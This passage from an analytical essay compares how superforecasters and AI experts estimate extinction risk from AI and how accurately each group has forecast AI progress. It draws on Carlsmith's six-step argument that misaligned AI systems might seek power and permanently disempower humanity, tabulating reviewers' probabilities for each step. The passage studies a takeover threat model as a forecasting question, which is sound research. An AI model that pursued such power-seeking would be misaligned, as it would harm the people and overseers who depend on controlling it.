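The survey included a small experiment that helps test whether knowledge causes concern. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article about preventing misuse of AI that did not discuss AGI or extinction. Participants became slightly more concerned afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings did not clearly raise concern more than the magazine article did. This is only weak evidence against the idea that knowledge causes concern, because reading one excerpt for less than five minutes is not the same as learning a field, and only 87 people continued past the readings,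 or about 22 per reading.

The most concerned participants in the survey knew slightly less about machine learning and engineering concepts than the others did, which gives some support to critics of the concerned side too. The relationship between expertise and concern therefore depends on the kind of expertise, since safety literacy went with more concern and technical knowledge, if anything, with less.

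None of these results can be applied directly to the tournament. Field measured agreement with statements, not probabilities. Although 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, a person who puts the risk at 0.38% could also agree. Most importantly, Field surveyed AI experts, so the results cannot show whether superforecasters who know more about AI give higher estimates.

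### Superforecasters who knew about AI

A review of Carlsmith's report allows a comparison between superforecasters with and without AI expertise. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, recommended a $231,000 contract for Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the report and make their own predictions. The results, which Carlsmith published in 2023, list ten of the 21 individual reviewers as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. All 21 were superforecasters and had the same report to review, so the comparison holds forecasting skill and exposure to one version of the argument roughly constant.

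The report breaks the danger into six steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened. They concern AI systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how they could gain power. Carlsmith multiplied his six probabilities to reach about 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070. Twelve other people, mostly philosophers and AI researchers, had reviewed the report separately. These are the medians of the individual answers, leaving out those that gave no usable number:

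| Step | Carlsmith | Other reviewers | Superforecasters, AI experts | Superforecasters, non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 70% | 75% | 60% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% | 82% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% | 65% | 40% |
| Misaligned ones seek power and do great damage (say, over $1 trillion) | 65% | 65% | 14% | 40% |
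| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 50% | 14% | 10% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 20% | 95% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 3% | 0.15% | about 0.3% |

The superforecasters with AI expertise were no more worried than those without it. Three of the non-experts gave overall answers that are hard to use, such as "less than 1%", but the non-experts' median is between 0.2% and 0.5% however those answers are interpreted. If ignorance of AI kept superforecasters' estimates low, the experts among them should have been closer to the other reviewers' estimate of 3%, but they were slightly further from it.

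The AI experts disagreed with each other more than the non-experts did. Three of the ten experts put the overall chance at 5% or higher, and three put it below one in ten million. Among the eleven non-experts, two gave clear answers of 5% or more, and one answered "20% or around 0%". Technical knowledge may have made people more confident without bringing their estimates closer together.

On the individual steps, the AI experts gave higher probabilities than the non-experts that such systems would be feasible by 2070 and that aligned ones would be much harder to build. But they gave only a 14% chance of damage on the scale of $1 trillion, perhaps because they expected people to notice and correct problems first. They were also much less willing to call permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe. That judgment depends partly on values, and Carlsmith gives it less weight for that reason.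 Leaving it out and multiplying each person's first five answers gives a median of about 0.08% for the AI experts and 0.26% for the others, so a dispute about values does not explain the result.

With only ten or eleven people in a group, one or two unusual reviewers can move these medians a long way. It is also unclear whether the "AI experts" build machine learning systems or have studied AI in some other way. And multiplying the probabilities of many steps may produce estimates that are too low, for instance if people forget that each step assumes the previous ones. Good Judgment asked about this problem in its questionnaire. One of the AI experts gave probabilities for the steps that multiply to 0.4%, but an overall estimate of 15%.

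The superforecasters expected such systems about as soon as the twelve other reviewers did, and their median for the difficulty of alignment was 50%, not far below the reviewers' 58%. The two groups differed mainly over whether misaligned systems would do enormous damage and then take control. Their overall estimates differed about tenfold, much as in the tournament, even though both groups had reviewed the same report. This is better evidence than the benchmark questions that the superforecasters' low estimates did not come from ignorance of AI progress. It is also evidence against the idea that they were unfamiliar with the argument, although reviewing one report doesn't make someone an expert on AI safety. The reviewers whom Open Philanthropy approached were not a random sample, and they included Nate Soares, whose estimate was above 77%.

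The superforecasters' estimates rose during the project. Their individual answers, from September 2022, had a median of 0.3%. They then discussed the questions as a team, other superforecasters joined, and by May 2023 the median was 1%. The group also gave a 6% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, loss of control over it would end humanity or drastically curtail its future by 2200. On a similar assumption, the tournament's superforecasters had given a 3% chance of extinction by 2200, and its AI experts 7%. The 6% is probably higher than the 3% partly because it covers more than extinction, but discussing the report in detail may also have raised some people's estimates. It is impossible to tell by how much, because new forecasters had joined and GPT-4 had been released.

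### What the 2023 skeptics admitted

Several skeptics in the 2023 collaboration admitted that they lacked technical knowledge, even though most of them had attended sessions with outside AI experts. When the institute asked about the future price of computing power, Blake, a skeptic, wrote, "I'm operating completely outside of my area of expertise here". Eve, another skeptic, called the question "very far away from my area of understanding" and relied on crude estimates of current trends. Rosenberg and colleagues note that skeptics without subject expertise were particularly candid about their limits when questions involved technical details.

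The admissions confirm that some skeptics lacked technical knowledge about the price of computing power, but this probably had little effect on their estimates of extinction risk. The price mostly affects how soon powerful AI will arrive, and the skeptics already thought it very probably would by 2100. Blake's doubts were about what goals such an AI would have, and knowing more about chip prices would not have resolved them.

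People who readily accepted correction about hardware still hardly moved towards the concerned group's estimates of extinction risk. They may have thought that knowing how AI works does not make someone an expert on whether it will cause human extinction. Some of the concerned participants were also modest about their numbers. One, Stella, described the basis of their forecast as a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate".

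## Which group has forecast AI more accurately so far

If the AI experts gave higher estimates of extinction risk because they understood AI better, they should also have forecast AI progress better. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published an early comparison of forecasts from the 2022 tournament with the outcomes of 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These questions covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. The institute counts 172 questions in the whole tournament, presumably because many of the original 59 asked about several dates.

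### Accuracy on all 38 questions

The institute reports accuracy in standard deviations, which show how large a difference is compared with the usual spread between individuals. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had almost identical scores. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. If scores followed a bell curve, a gap of that size would separate an average participant from one who did better than 57% of the others. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about the 3rd percentile.

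Individual participants still failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

Although the two groups tied overall, both overestimated progress in climate technology and underestimated progress in AI. The experts' forecasts for climate technology were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. On AI, the superforecasters' forecasts were further off.

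### Accuracy on AI

The institute published the probability each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred. For the three test scores, this is presumably the probability of a score at least that high.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on Massive Multitask Language Understanding | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
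| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

The experts did better on all four. This is consistent with the groups' similar median forecasts of test scores for 2030, because people can agree on the most likely outcome but disagree about how likely a much better one is.

The Olympiad result surprised both groups most. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, three years after the tournament. The experts' median forecast was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035.

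The experts' errors on the three tests were not very large. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should see a quarter of results land in the top quarter of their probability distribution. The superforecasters' errors on the first two tests are harder to attribute to bad luck, because results that good should occur less than a tenth of the time if their forecasts were well calibrated.

The experts were less wrong about AI than the superforecasters, which is some evidence that they knew more about it. But the climate results suggest another explanation: specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field. They would then do better than generalists when the field moves quickly, as AI did, and worse when it moves slowly, as green hydrogen and carbon capture did. This tendency would explain both results, whereas superior knowledge explains only the one for AI. However, different specialists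 answered the AI and climate questions, so the AI experts may have had good reasons for their optimism that the climate experts lacked.

### Why both groups expected too little

The tournament took place just before ChatGPT made recent AI progress obvious to the public. Machine learning researchers had not expected this progress either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, reports that researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in mid-2022, months before ChatGPT's release, thought AI would need years to write a high school history essay.

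Forecasters may also have predicted too little progress by extending early trends in test scores, which often rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off near the top. Superforecasters may have been more prone to this error if, as Peter McCluskey found, many of them saw recent progress as another round of hype.

Forecasters who know about this pattern can also overestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which some people relied on the pattern to forecast 2025 scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The best score was 72% at the time, and they expected it to reach about 90%, but it ended the year near 80%. The errors of 2022 therefore don't prove that forecasters will always underestimate AI.

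An earlier contest might have shown whether superforecasters are worse than experts at forecasting AI, but accounts of it conflict. From 2021 to 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, collected forecasts of AI scores on tests including MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the superforecasters, from the forecasting company Hypermind, were the furthest off. Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the public forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says the experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. Both accounts could be right if they refer to different experts, since Steinhardt is an expert himself and may have done better than his colleagues. The contest is good evidence that people underestimated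 AI progress, but it doesn't reliably show which group did so more.

### Accuracy and estimates of extinction risk

The institute also checked whether participants who made more accurate short-run forecasts gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. It then divided participants into four equal groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of risk by 2100. Again, it found no consistent relationship between accuracy and estimated risk.

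A weak relationship could still exist. If the comparison included about 110 people, roughly the number who finished the tournament, a measured correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to 0.19. Luck also makes a relationship harder to detect. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in accuracy, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and estimates of risk would show up as only 0.15, which a sample of this size could easily miss.

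General accuracy also doesn't measure knowledge of AI, since a participant could score well by predicting the price of hydrogen. A better test of the expertise explanation would compare participants within each group, to see whether the superforecasters who expected faster AI progress also gave higher estimates of AI extinction risk. But four results are too few to distinguish skill from luck in individual participants.

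### Skill at predicting other people's forecasts

The tournament paid participants for predicting the two groups' answers about 2100, a method called reciprocal scoring. If a group of good forecasters is likely to come close to the truth, participants who can't find out the group's answers in advance may predict them best by working out the truth themselves. This seems to work on short-run questions, based on the institute's trial with members of the public.

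On extinction questions, a participant can earn the reward by predicting what superforecasters think, without working out the true risk. Suppose someone believes that the risk from AI is 10% but expects the superforecasters' median to be 0.4%. They should predict 0.4%, and if they are right about the median, they will earn almost the full reward whether the true risk is 10%, 0.4% or zero.

The Forecasting Research Institute calls skill at this task "intersubjective accuracy" and was testing whether it could be an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting. It found that participants with more of this skill gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, not only AI. Nobody can know yet whether these participants are also better at forecasting such events. If they are, the finding would be good evidence for the skeptics.

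The finding could also come from people assuming that others think as they do. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.4%, and expects everyone to agree, will predict the superforecasters' median almost exactly and miss the experts' 3% by less than three percentage points. With the same assumption, someone who puts the risk at 30% will miss both medians by at least 27 points. If the score counts errors in percentage points, the first person will seem much better at judging other people's views, though neither considered them. The participants most worried about AI did overestimate how worried others were, which fits this explanation.

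Not all good forecasters outside the tournament give low estimates. A commenter under the institute's announcement noted that several of the forecasters Scott Alexander singled out after his 2023 forecasting competition, including Samotsvety and Metaculus, put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that the forecasters' social circles might explain their views.

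### Forecasts made since 2025

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, has begun to provide newer evidence, though many of its experts are economists or policy researchers. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025 about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

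That makes the experts' forecasts look about five years too late, but the result depended on very few problems. The hard part of the test contained 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. No earlier model had solved more than one, though together they had solved three. Not all superforecasters had low expectations of AI, since the most optimistic quarter expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

By spring 2026 the two groups' forecasts were close, and on some questions the superforecasters expected faster progress. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the figure from METR, which runs the test, was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the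 end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Both groups therefore expected AI to get little further in more than seven months than it actually did in under three weeks. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so some panellists may have seen the result before they answered. The superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks in 2028, and the experts expected it in 2030. The superforecasters' date looks better so far, but neither has been proved right.

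A similar difference appeared when the institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of how well AI systems predict events. The superforecasters' median answer was 2028 and the experts' was 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters by July 2026. For one of them, from the company Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 41% of the time.

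This question also remains open, because the AI systems have drawn level with the human forecasters but not beaten them. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores come from a single round in 2024. The objection is fair, and the institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

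Superforecasters have also changed their general expectations of AI more than experts have. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, halving the gap in nine months. If AI's rapid progress caused the change, it narrowed this gap more than months of debate narrowed the one on extinction.

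### From four test results to extinction

The experts' lead on the 2022 AI questions rests on four results that were not independent. All four measured how well AI handles language or mathematics, so the same advances in language models could have improved them all. The more closely the results were connected, the less strongly they favour the experts.

If the four results were independent, the experts' probabilities imply a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' imply about 1 in 32,000. The results would then be 65 times as likely under the experts' view of AI progress as under the superforecasters'. If the results were so closely connected that an Olympiad gold would guarantee the other three, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold, which the experts put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%, a ratio of less than four. The lower ratio is probably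 nearer the truth, because a single surprise about language models could account for most of what happened.

The questions that resolve in 2030 may help, but some can provide much more evidence than others. One question is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

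Better forecasts of AI progress would also settle only part of the dispute about extinction, since the two groups disagreed about the danger even when both assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. None of the 38 resolved questions tested whether people could control an AGI, or what it would do if they couldn't.
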